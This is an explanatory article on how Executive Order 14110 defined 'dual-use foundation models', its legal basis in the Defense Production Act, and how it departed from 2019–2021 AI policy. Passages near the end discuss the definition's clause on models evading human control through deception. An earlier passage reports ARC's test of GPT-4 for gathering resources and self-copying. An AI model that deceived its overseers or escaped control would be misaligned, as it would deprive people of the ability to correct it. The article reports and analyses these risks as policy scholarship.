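# Dual-Use Foundation Models as a National Security Category in Executive Order 14110

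## Executive Order 14110 and the terms needed to read it

Executive Order 14110 was a presidential directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Its subjects ranged from visas for engineers to the algorithms that welfare offices use. Section 4.2 treated one kind of AI model, the "dual-use foundation model", as a matter of national security and required the Department of Commerce to make developers of these models report to the government.

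*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's official text in the Federal Register, placed the duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. The duty applied even if the company had not sold or released the model and nobody had misused it. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered most models only if their training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

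The firm had to report what it was training or planned to train, who owned and held the finished model, how it protected the training process and the model, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report that too, whether or not they trained models on it. These provisions required no license and gave no official the power to stop a training run, so a company that reported everything could carry on as before.

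### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the President, usually to the departments that work for him. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but hardly anyone disputes that the President has that power. Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer for the Congressional Research Service (CRS, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress), that an order has legal force only where it draws on a power the President already holds. That power comes from either Article II of the Constitution or an act of Congress. Orders on foreign or military affairs often rely on the Constitution, but few domestic orders rely on it alone.

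A President who wants something from a private company therefore needs a statute. Lawyers cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* for this rule. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress authorized the seizure. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case as their guide. He wrote that the President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will.

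Section 4.2 cited the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct, fund and collect information from industry for the national defense. By citing a statute, the order claimed authorization from Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson considered presidential power strongest. A court could still have questioned whether the act authorized Section 4.2's requirements. Richards notes that Presidents generally get more leeway on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic matters. For that reason alone, treating a commercial product as a security concern probably gave the order some legal advantage.

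In the order, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. The work went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls and surveys of the defense industrial base. Because the demands for reports come from an agency, a company can challenge them under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute for challenging federal agencies. The Supreme Court has held that the act does not allow direct review of the President's own actions.

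The order did not bind the whole federal government. Its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which Biden only encouraged to act. For example, he suggested that the Federal Trade Commission consider writing rules on competition in AI, but set no deadline.

The Biden administration relied on its executive powers because Congress could not agree on legislation, according to *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An executive order is less durable than legislation. A valid order stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, but the next President can cancel it immediately with a new order, without consulting anybody.

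Richards gives an example of presidents repeatedly revoking their predecessors' orders. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. Congress can end such a cycle by writing an order's contents into statute, but it did not do so for section 4.2.

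Seventeen days after the order was signed, researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) published *By the Numbers* (2023), a count of the order's tasks. It suggested that the tight deadlines might reflect a wish to finish before a new President could revoke the order.

### Models, weights and compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. A developer trains one on an enormous body of text, mostly by having it predict missing or upcoming words. The text contains the right answers, so nobody has to label them by hand. The order's term for this is "self-supervision". Customers then use the same model to draft contracts, write software or answer questions about chemistry. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues named this type of model in a 2021 paper, *On the Opportunities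 and Risks of Foundation Models*.

The order's category is narrower, and covered only large foundation models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Official usage has sometimes blurred this distinction. NTIA's *Glossary*, from a report by the Commerce agency that advises the President on telecommunications, treats "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms, though it notes that AI researchers use "foundation model" more broadly and that not all such models have dual-use capabilities.

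A model contains numbers called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and large language models have billions. The order calls each parameter a "model weight", but people tend to say "parameters" when discussing size and "weights" when they mean the file that holds the learned values.

Thieves would want the file containing a model's weights because whoever holds the weights can run the model without the developer's help. Developers may have several such files to guard. NTIA distinguishes among weights from the main training run, weights saved partway through it, and weights from later fine-tuning, which is further training for a narrower purpose.

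Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights the public can download. Users can then study, adapt and run these models on their own machines. They can also remove superficial safeguards, as NTIA points out, and give a model permissions that its developer never intended. This is the background to the questions in section 4.2 about who owns and possesses the weights and what protects them.

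Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The order counted both floating-point operations, which work on numbers in a form of scientific notation, and integer operations, which work on whole numbers. Hardware speed is measured in operations per second, and multiplying it by running time gives the total. Section 4.2 used total operations for models and theoretical peak speed for computing clusters.

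A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It appeals to regulators because a developer has to plan and pay for the computation before training begins, and so can estimate the total when nobody can yet be sure what the finished model will be able to do.

The order defines red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. Testers act as adversaries. They might try to get a model to help with a weapon, or check whether it can find and exploit security holes in software. The tests often take place in a controlled setting with the developer's cooperation. Section 4.2 required the developer to hand over the results.

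### What "dual-use" meant

The term "dual-use" comes from export control, the body of law that governs which goods and technologies may leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* explains that, under the Export Administration Regulations, a dual-use item has both civil applications and applications in terrorism, military affairs or weapons of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. Much of what the regulations cover is dual-use, but they also cover items that are not.

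Executive Order 14110 used "dual-use" in a somewhat different sense. A laser is dual-use because both surgeons and armies can use it. The order applied the label to models that were good, or nearly good, at particular dangerous tasks. One of its examples is helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, which fits the older meaning fairly well. Another is evading human control through deception, which does not fit, because the danger lies in what the model itself might do, even without a hostile user.

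The label also did not restrict exports. Section 4.2 required developers to report but did not limit whom they could sell to. The term did suit the agency in charge, the Bureau of Industry and Security. In the bureau's press release for a later rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Thea Rozman Kendler, the official responsible for export administration, referred to "the dual-use nature of advanced AI".

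### A small part of a large order

Most of Executive Order 14110 had nothing to do with dual-use foundation models. The CRS report *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists the order's requirements section by section and identifies more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities.

| Section of the order | Subject | Requirements |
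|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | 27 |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | 21 |
| 6 | Workers | 4 |
| 7 | Bias and civil rights | 9 |
| 8 | Consumer protection | 9 |
| 9 | Privacy | 6 |
| 10 | Federal use of AI | 29 |
| 11 | International leadership | 6 |

These total 111, and four of them are in section 4.2. Two of the four concern the reports and the technical conditions that trigger them. The other two directed Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies with foreign customers.

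The rest of the order assigns tasks across the federal government. The Justice Department had to report on AI in criminal justice, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had to issue guidance on AI in housing decisions. The Department of Labor had to publish practices that employers could adopt to limit harm to their staff. On privacy, the White House budget office had to look into the personal data that agencies buy from commercial sellers. Large agencies had to appoint chief AI officers. The order also called for a toolkit for schools, guidance for patent examiners, and two three-month AI competitions hosted by the Department of Veterans Affairs.

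Stanford HAI counted more finely and found 150 requirements. The largest group, with 21, dealt with hiring and keeping people with AI skills in the federal government. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that such counts show breadth but reveal little about importance, since one requirement may be a memo and another a new regulatory system.

Section 4.2 mattered more than its share of the list suggests because it applied outside the government. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as one that applies mainly to government and not to the private sector. That is fair for the order as a whole, but the reporting duty was the conspicuous exception. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) reports that when White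 House officials announced in January 2024 that agencies had met every 90-day deadline, they included the new obligation on developers among the achievements.

Other parts of section 4 also used the category. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write testing guidelines, especially for these models, and another Commerce office had to study what happens when their weights become public.

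### Timeline

The order lasted less than fifteen months. BIS gave the date of its survey in the preamble to its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The Congressional Research Service records the revocation and the 2026 order.

- **30 October 2023:** Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
- **26 January 2024:** BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models.
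- **11 September 2024:** BIS published a proposed rule that would have made the reports quarterly.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a new category, the "covered frontier model", and a voluntary government review before release.

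## Choosing what to govern: uses and adoption in 2019–2021, models in 2023

The federal government published a good deal of AI policy between 2019 and 2021, mostly urging officials to use the technology more. Officials usually took an application-based approach to rules, addressing the risks of each particular use of AI. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, instead applied to large models before anyone had chosen a use for them. Some parts of the order departed from the earlier approach more sharply than others.

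### Two orders about putting AI to work

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859*, issued on 11 February 2019, aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI. Most of its instructions concerned research budgets, federal data and worker training. Agencies that fund research had to treat AI as a budget priority, and every agency had to review its data and models for material that outside researchers could use. Six agency heads, including the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, had to favor AI projects when they allocated time on their high-performance computers. The order treated computing power as a resource for the government to distribute, whereas the 2023 order required companies to report it.

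The 2019 order defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI". That definition works for a spending plan, but it excluded private companies' models.

The section headed "Guidance for Regulation of AI Applications" required the White House budget office to write a memorandum on how agencies should approach technologies and industries that use AI, including ways to lower barriers to that use. Agencies with regulatory powers then had 180 days to review those powers and file plans. Under this scheme, a medical device regulator would consider AI in medical devices, but no one was responsible for considering a model that was not yet part of a product.

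In November 2020, the budget office issued its final memorandum, which covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn specialized tasks. The office deliberately excluded general AI as more theoretical.

In the 2019 order, Trump also sought to stop "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" from acquiring American AI, and he gave his national security adviser 120 days to deliver an action plan. The plan could be classified in full, so the public documents may understate how much officials were thinking about security. Still, the order did not mention the possibility that an American company might build something dangerous.

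The Trump administration issued *Executive Order 13960* on 3 December 2020 to govern the federal government's own use of AI. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in Government* described the order as guidance for federal agencies adopting the technology. The order set nine principles, including that AI be accurate, understandable and open to monitoring. It also required agencies to list their AI use cases every year and publish the lists as far as the law and secrecy allowed. An agency that found a use at odds with the order had 120 days to draw up a plan to fix or retire it.

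This approach depended closely on knowing the use in advance. For example, one of the nine principles required agencies to keep each application consistent with "the use cases for which that AI was trained". An official can check that for a program trained to predict when a truck will need new brakes. But developers don't train a foundation model for any particular use, so the official would have nothing to compare the application with.

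The order also excluded the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors, and research and development. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 later focused on development, when a company is still training its model.

### Adoption at the Pentagon

The Department of Defense released the summary of its AI strategy on 12 February 2019. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted that the summary appeared a day after Trump's order and was based on a classified document. The Pentagon's summary named China, which Trump's order had not, and said that Chinese and Russian spending on military AI threatened to erode American advantages.

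The strategy's first sentence directs the department to "accelerate the adoption of AI". The strategy's examples include software that picks out useful information from imagery, warns crews of hidden dangers, or predicts which parts of an F-16 or a Bradley fighting vehicle are about to fail. A new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would find promising uses, build prototypes and spread the ones that worked. The harms the department's officials foresaw were those of moving too slowly, such as obsolete equipment, weaker alliances and lost access to markets.

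In the summary, the department promised research on AI systems that have fewer accidents, resist hacking and behave less unexpectedly. It also warned of "emergent effects" when two or more systems interact, and referred to "near- and long-term AI safety". The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* was therefore a little unfair in reporting that the summary presented the military's embrace of AI in solely positive terms. But the department's safety plans mainly covered systems that the military itself would field. The department also planned to contribute data and research to the open-source community to find talent and technology. By 2023, the White House wanted a study of the risks of developers publishing a model's weights.

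A year after the strategy, the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles that an advisory board had spent 15 months preparing. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, the military's AI had to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" meant that each system would have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department would test it within those uses. "Governable" meant that people could disengage or deactivate a deployed system that showed unintended behavior.

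The last principle addresses a danger similar to one in the 2023 order, a model that evades human control. But the Pentagon expected to operate its own systems and to be able to turn them off. Section 4.2 dealt with models that private companies owned and ran, which the government had no way to turn off.

### What Congress and its commission wanted

Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of the annual defense bill, which became law on 1 January 2021 over Trump's veto. The act set up a White House office to coordinate AI research, an advisory committee, and a task force to plan shared computing and data for researchers. It also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, but it imposed no reporting requirements on companies that train models.

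The act gave the country a working legal definition of AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces the definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes both spam filters and chatbots.

The longest document of the period was the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which ran to more than 700 pages. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* took the report's main message to be that the Defense Department should field AI quickly.

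The chapter summaries in the commission's *The Final Report* support this. The commission said the military should have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025, and that spy agencies stood to gain more from rapid adoption than any other part of national security. It also said the country should stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in chips. To achieve that lead, the commissioners asked for a 40 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing and at least $15 billion in subsidies for domestic plants, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*.

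The ideas behind the 2023 category appear in the report, mostly in passing. In an overview chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners put "more general artificial intelligence" last in a list of five research frontiers and commented that existing systems had "narrow and deep competencies". The full report adds that more general systems might arrive in leaps and bring risks that call for new policy. It advises the government to monitor progress but does not turn that advice into a reporting duty for developers.

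This was an ordinary view at the time. *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of Stanford's long-running AI100 expert study of the field, also classed all the leading applications of the day as narrow.

In the same overview, the commissioners gave language models one sentence, writing that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose prose was almost indistinguishable from a human's. An endnote cites OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3. Two notes earlier, they wrote that current machine learning was limited to narrow tasks, generalized poorly, and needed large amounts of labeled data. GPT-3 already fit this description poorly, because OpenAI had trained it on unlabeled text and it could attempt new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. The commissioners had cited evidence of a different kind of AI, but they treated it as a forecast of better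 translation.

They counted computing power as one part of a "stack" that also included data, algorithms, applications, integration and talent, which they called the most essential. They also described the powerful computing behind machine learning as widely available. The 2023 order, by contrast, used a very large amount of computing to identify a handful of developers.

The report has no chapter on loss of human control over AI. The closest are a chapter on autonomous weapons, which discusses strategic risks, and one on how far people can justifiably trust AI systems. In the *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and his deputy, Robert Work, worried that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts. Their concern was how hostile governments and criminals would use AI.

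The commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* called AI as a whole "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology". To protect such technologies, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2021) recommended better export controls, closer screening of foreign investment and stronger protection for research. These measures keep technology away from foreigners, but the government would not have learned from them what model a company in California was about to train.

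### An export control on one kind of software

One binding AI rule from these years is the most exact example of the government's application-based approach. In November 2018 BIS asked the public about controlling exports of emerging technologies, and its list included whole fields of AI such as deep learning, computer vision and natural language processing. The rule it issued in January 2020 controlled a single application, software for analyzing geospatial imagery (pictures and measurements of places on Earth).

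The rule covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network then standard in image recognition, to analyze such imagery. The software also had to do all of the following:

- give the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- adjust the examples for differences in scale, color and rotation;
- train the network to detect the object from those examples;
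- find the object in other imagery by matching rotational patterns.

The entry required a license to export software to any country except Canada, but only if the software met every condition. BIS put the control in a temporary category that lasts a year unless the bureau extends it, which gave the government time to seek agreement from allies.

Because the conditions were so precise, an exporter could read them and know whether the rule applied. A firm that used the same type of network to sort photographs of fruit could ignore it. The military concern was also clear, since an army that can search satellite pictures automatically can find targets faster.

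The BIS rule was so precise that it could miss a general model. A model that accepts images can look for vehicles in a satellite photograph if a user asks it to, but its developer did not specially design it for that task, and it may never carry out the steps in the rule. BIS could write another entry for that use, and for every other worrying use of the same model, but it would be describing one product repeatedly. The order's category avoids this repetition but misses specialized programs. A small program built only to find missile launchers would fall outside section 4.2, however well it worked, because it is neither large nor general.

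### Uses and models compared

The table sets the main documents of 2019–2021 beside section 4.2. The rest of Executive Order 14110 belongs mostly in the left-hand column.

| Point of comparison | Documents of 2019–2021 | Section 4.2 of the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Object governed | A use of AI, or software built for one | A large general model, and the computing cluster that could train one |
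| Moment of intervention | When an agency designs, buys or runs a system, or a firm exports one | From the plan to train a model onward |
| Who is addressed | Mostly federal agencies; exporters in the geospatial rule | Private developers and owners of clusters |
| Harm feared | Falling behind rivals, losing technology to them, or losing public trust through faulty systems | A model that helps people build weapons or attack computers, or that escapes control |
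| Lever | Budgets, principles and inventories; export licenses | Compulsory reports |

Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look in a table. Executive Order 13960 covered the design and development of an agency's AI as well as its operation, so the older approach did not always begin at deployment. But an agency had to know what a system was for before it could apply the order's principles.

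The older approach was sometimes stricter than the order. Under the geospatial rule, BIS could block a sale by refusing a license, while Section 4.2 gave the government no such power over models. The order did, however, cover more of what a company did inside the United States.

The strongest reason for moving from governing uses to governing models is that people planning certain harms will not disclose how they use AI. Rules on uses depend on disclosure, as when a bank tells its regulator that it uses AI to assess loans and the regulator checks whether it discriminates. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent is already planning a crime and will not list that use in an inventory. If the government wants to act before that person does, the developer is one of the few parties it can question.

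For most other harms, the case for governing uses is stronger than the case for governing models. A model's errors matter more when it is deciding who gets bail than when it is recommending films, and a report on its training would reveal little about either use. Regulators of banks, hospitals and employers already know their fields, and rules about particular uses don't restrict harmless ones. The 2023 order kept the application-based approach for nearly all of these harms, which seems right.

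### What changed between 2021 and 2023

BIS took a large step away from judging individual uses in October 2022, when it restricted exports to China of chips that passed set thresholds for processing performance and for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Officials justified the controls by citing uses in weapons, military planning and surveillance. But BIS could not tell from a chip how its buyer would use it, so it based the controls on what the hardware could do. It also restricted items destined for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined by peak speed and physical volume. The 2023 order defined a large-scale computing cluster similarly, by its peak speed and the network connecting its machines in one data center. BIS, which would collect the reports, therefore already had some practice in regulating AI by technical quantities.

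The models had also changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The company reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, without specific training for it. It could also write working software and answer questions about chemistry. These abilities made it much harder to maintain the budget office's 2020 position that AI applicable across many fields was theoretical.

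OpenAI had also begun testing for dangers that looking at any single use would not reveal. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, checked whether the model could gather resources and copy itself, and found early versions ineffective at this. The result was reassuring, but the government knew it only because OpenAI chose to have the test done and publish the result.

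OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computing used in training, citing both competition and safety. The GPT-3 paper had disclosed such details three years earlier. Officials could no longer rely on papers to learn how large the leading models had become, which is perhaps the most practical argument for a duty to report.

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks with governments and one another, and protecting unreleased model weights. Several of the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. This defined a class of models by their power, whatever their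 use, but did not specify a unit for measuring that power. Nobody could compel the companies to keep their promises.

A paper published the same month made the case for going further. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, who included researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their argument has three main premises:

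- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what a model can do until after training, or even after release.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- Abilities spread quickly, because thieves can steal a model, its owner can publish it, and competitors can reproduce it.

If all of these hold, a regulator who waits for a harmful use will often act too late. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted safety standards for developers, registration and reporting so that regulators could anticipate developments, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licenses. They discussed a compute threshold as one way to decide which models to cover and gave 10^26 operations as an example.

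Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, replied within days. He argued that the maker of a general model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it except by keeping it from people. He thought strict rules on development would therefore leave the most powerful models with a few companies and governments. He considered that a serious danger in itself and preferred rules on uses.

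Howard's objection is strong against licensing but much weaker against section 4.2, which required only reports. The order made reporting compulsory and told NIST to write guidelines, but it left out the third measure Anderljung and colleagues had proposed, enforcement of safety standards. Someone who shares Howard's view might still worry that a government that has learned to identify these models can later restrict them more easily.

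### What is known about the drafting

The public record of how officials wrote the order is thin. The White House said in its July announcement that it was developing an executive order, so work was under way at least three months before the signing. The Associated Press, citing deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed, reported that Biden grew more concerned about AI after the two men watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. The anecdote helps explain the President's concern but not the wording of section 3(k).

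In the July commitments, companies agreed to test their models for several dangers, including help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the effects of giving a model tools, and self-replication. Until NIST wrote its guidance, the order required developers to hand over any test results they had on those same subjects. The overlap is too close to be an accident, and it suggests that the drafters turned part of a promise into a duty. The July list also included bias and discrimination, which are not on the order's interim list of test results.

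*Frontier AI Regulation* had offered 10^26 as an example, and the order used the same figure. This match is harder to interpret because 10^26 is a round number a little above most outside estimates for the largest models of the day, and two groups could have arrived at it separately.

Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, had played a key role in drafting the order and had advanced its reporting requirements for powerful models, citing a researcher with knowledge of the process and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. It also reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Critics saw a narrow group steering policy. The article is good evidence that RAND's advice mattered, but it does not establish who chose the definition or the threshold.

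Jason Matheny, RAND's president at the time, had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The people who shaped policy in 2023 therefore included at least one who had signed the commission's 2021 report. Two years after signing it, he led RAND as it pressed for reports on individual models.

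### How much of a break

The official plan for governing AI in government was still the 2020 plan when chatbots arrived. In December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Congress told the Office of Management and Budget what to consider when writing guidance on federal AI. The list included the commission's recommended practices and the principles of Executive Order 13960, according to the text of the provision on CustomsMobile.

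Most of Executive Order 14110 also governed AI by its uses, much like the 2020 order. Biden asked the Labor Department to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all the hours they work. He asked the Justice Department to address discrimination in automated systems. The budget office's guidance under the order, issued in March 2024, sorted federal AI systems by what agencies used them for and set stricter conditions for those that affect people's rights or safety.

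The order also kept the earlier emphasis on adoption. It called for a national security memorandum to guide the military and intelligence agencies on the "continued adoption" of AI. It required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that used AI, such as large language models, to help find and fix flaws in government software. The Energy Department had to seek partnerships to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. The government wanted companies to report the largest models, but it was also encouraging some uses of the technology, and BIS later made the defense industry's need for such models part of its legal case.

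The order took its definition of AI directly from the 2020 act, but this matters little because the definition is broad enough for almost any AI policy and has no bearing on which models companies had to report. Section 3(k) determined that with its own tests of size, generality and danger, none of which appears in the act's definition.

The idea of applying the Defense Production Act to AI was at least two and a half years old when Biden issued the order. In April 2021, CSET published *A DPA for the 21st Century* by James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker argued that the government could use the act to encourage both the development and the governance of AI if Congress updated it and officials used its powers fully. The subtitle, *Securing America's AI National Security Innovation Base*, reflects his main concern, which was whether the country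 would have the industry it needed. He did not propose the order's particular category of models.

The government had questioned the AI industry even earlier. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, note that BIS has mostly used the act's information-gathering power to survey industries that matter to defense, and that it last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. Such a survey describes an industry at one moment, whereas Section 4.2 demanded information "on an ongoing basis" about particular models.

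The order therefore broke with earlier policy only in a small part, but the change there was substantial. None of the main documents of 2019–2021 had made a private developer answerable to the government because of the general abilities of a model it intended to train. Baker's proposal and the 1994 survey suggest that the legal route was less improvised than it might seem, and the chip controls had already provided a way to set technical thresholds. Governing models by their general abilities was new, and officials used to considering a system's purpose now had to decide which models the order covered.

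## Deciding whether a model meets the definition

Under section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110, a dual-use foundation model must meet five conditions. It must be trained on broad data, use self-supervision, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Nobody can test a model for dangerous skills until it exists, so the duty to report depended on the compute threshold in section 4.2 instead.

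### The kind of model

Much of section 3(k) follows the definition of "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), where Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term. They thought "language model" was too narrow, because the same approach worked on images and other material. They also thought "general-purpose model" did not convey that these models are unfinished and need adapting. They chose "foundation" to suggest an incomplete base on which others build, and they worried that a flaw in the base would affect everything built on it.

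The earlier definition of a foundation model described a research trend. It had no minimum size and did not mention weapons or security. Executive Order 14110 added a minimum size and a list of dangers, so its definition covers a much smaller class of models.

The order gives no measure of "broad data". Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, complain that policy documents on large training sets never state how much data is enough, so companies can argue that they are exempt. Breadth is even harder to measure than quantity, since an enormous data set may still cover only one subject. Text from across the internet is clearly broad. All the world's public software is harder to classify, because the programs serve many purposes but nearly all the material is code.

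The word "generally" makes self-supervision a weak condition. It may mean that the model learned mostly this way, or only that models of this kind usually do. Under the second reading, a model trained entirely on labeled examples could still qualify. The ambiguity makes little difference for large language models, which learn mainly by self-supervision even when developers later refine them with human ratings.

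The only number in the definition, "at least tens of billions" of parameters, is vague. The plural suggests 20 billion or more, but Gupta and colleagues record it as more than 10 billion, so it is unclear whether a model with 12 billion meets the threshold. GPT-3, with 175 billion, clearly does, while its predecessor GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, does not. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they process, but the full count is probably the right one to use because section 3(k) refers to what a model "contains".

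The drafters also left "a wide range of contexts" undefined. A model that can draft contracts and answer questions about chemistry surely qualifies. One that only writes software might, since hospitals, banks and armies all need software. In a commentary published three days after the signing, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) took the category to mean highly capable general models such as GPT-4. Gupta and colleagues likewise find the definition closer to what people usually call "general purpose" than to "dual-use", and think "general purpose" might work better in regulation.

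### Performance at dangerous tasks

The fifth condition requires "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order doesn't specify a minimum score or whose performance to compare the model with. A model that answers virology questions as well as a graduate student would rate highly against the general public but not against a professor. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, contrasts this condition with the size of a data set, which a company can establish objectively. Tests that accurately measure the abilities of general models are notoriously hard to design.

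Section 3(k) lists three dangers as examples, introduced by the words "such as by". None is specifically about economic security, so a developer whose model could manipulate commodity markets would have had little guidance. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system, still used the list because there was no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability.

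The first example of a danger is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Judging whether the difference is substantial requires a baseline. People can already learn a good deal from search engines and libraries, so a tester would have to compare novices who have the model with novices who have only those sources. Gupta and colleagues emphasize this point and note that chemists have used computers to discover drugs since the 1980s. The example covers only non-experts, so a model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen deadlier would have to qualify under the definition's general language about serious risk.

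The second capability in the definition is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many possible targets. A program that finds flaws but cannot exploit them meets only part of this description, and one that can break into only a single brand of router does not cover enough targets. The same capability is equally useful to people protecting their own software. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani argue in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that such automated tools have historically favored defenders, who can fix a bug before they ship the product. But section 3(k) depends on what a model can do, so a model used only for defense would still count.

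The third danger is that a model permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The main federal documents of 2019–2021 had no equivalent for private companies' models. The drafters did not specify whether the evader is the model, which might deceive its operators, or a person, who might use the model to deceive a regulator. NTIA assumed that the AI system does the evading, and in 2024 called the risk "as-yet speculative". The agency thought that loss of control would probably require abilities beyond those of known systems, and wider permissions than developers then gave them. That judgment concerned the AI agents of 2024, and a later model could meet the condition without any change to the wording.

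Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, objected that this clause is open-ended enough to cover almost any general-purpose system that generates text or images. The clause does not say who or what does the evading, which gives his objection some support. However, the rest of the definition requires that the model be highly capable at the evasion and that the evasion pose a serious risk, so a chatbot that sometimes misleads its users does not qualify.

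### Easy modification and safeguards

A model also meets the fifth condition if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous performance. People can modify a finished model by fine-tuning it on new examples, connecting it to tools such as a code editor, or training it to stop refusing certain requests. Narayanan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning costs far less than the original training and can greatly change how a model behaves.

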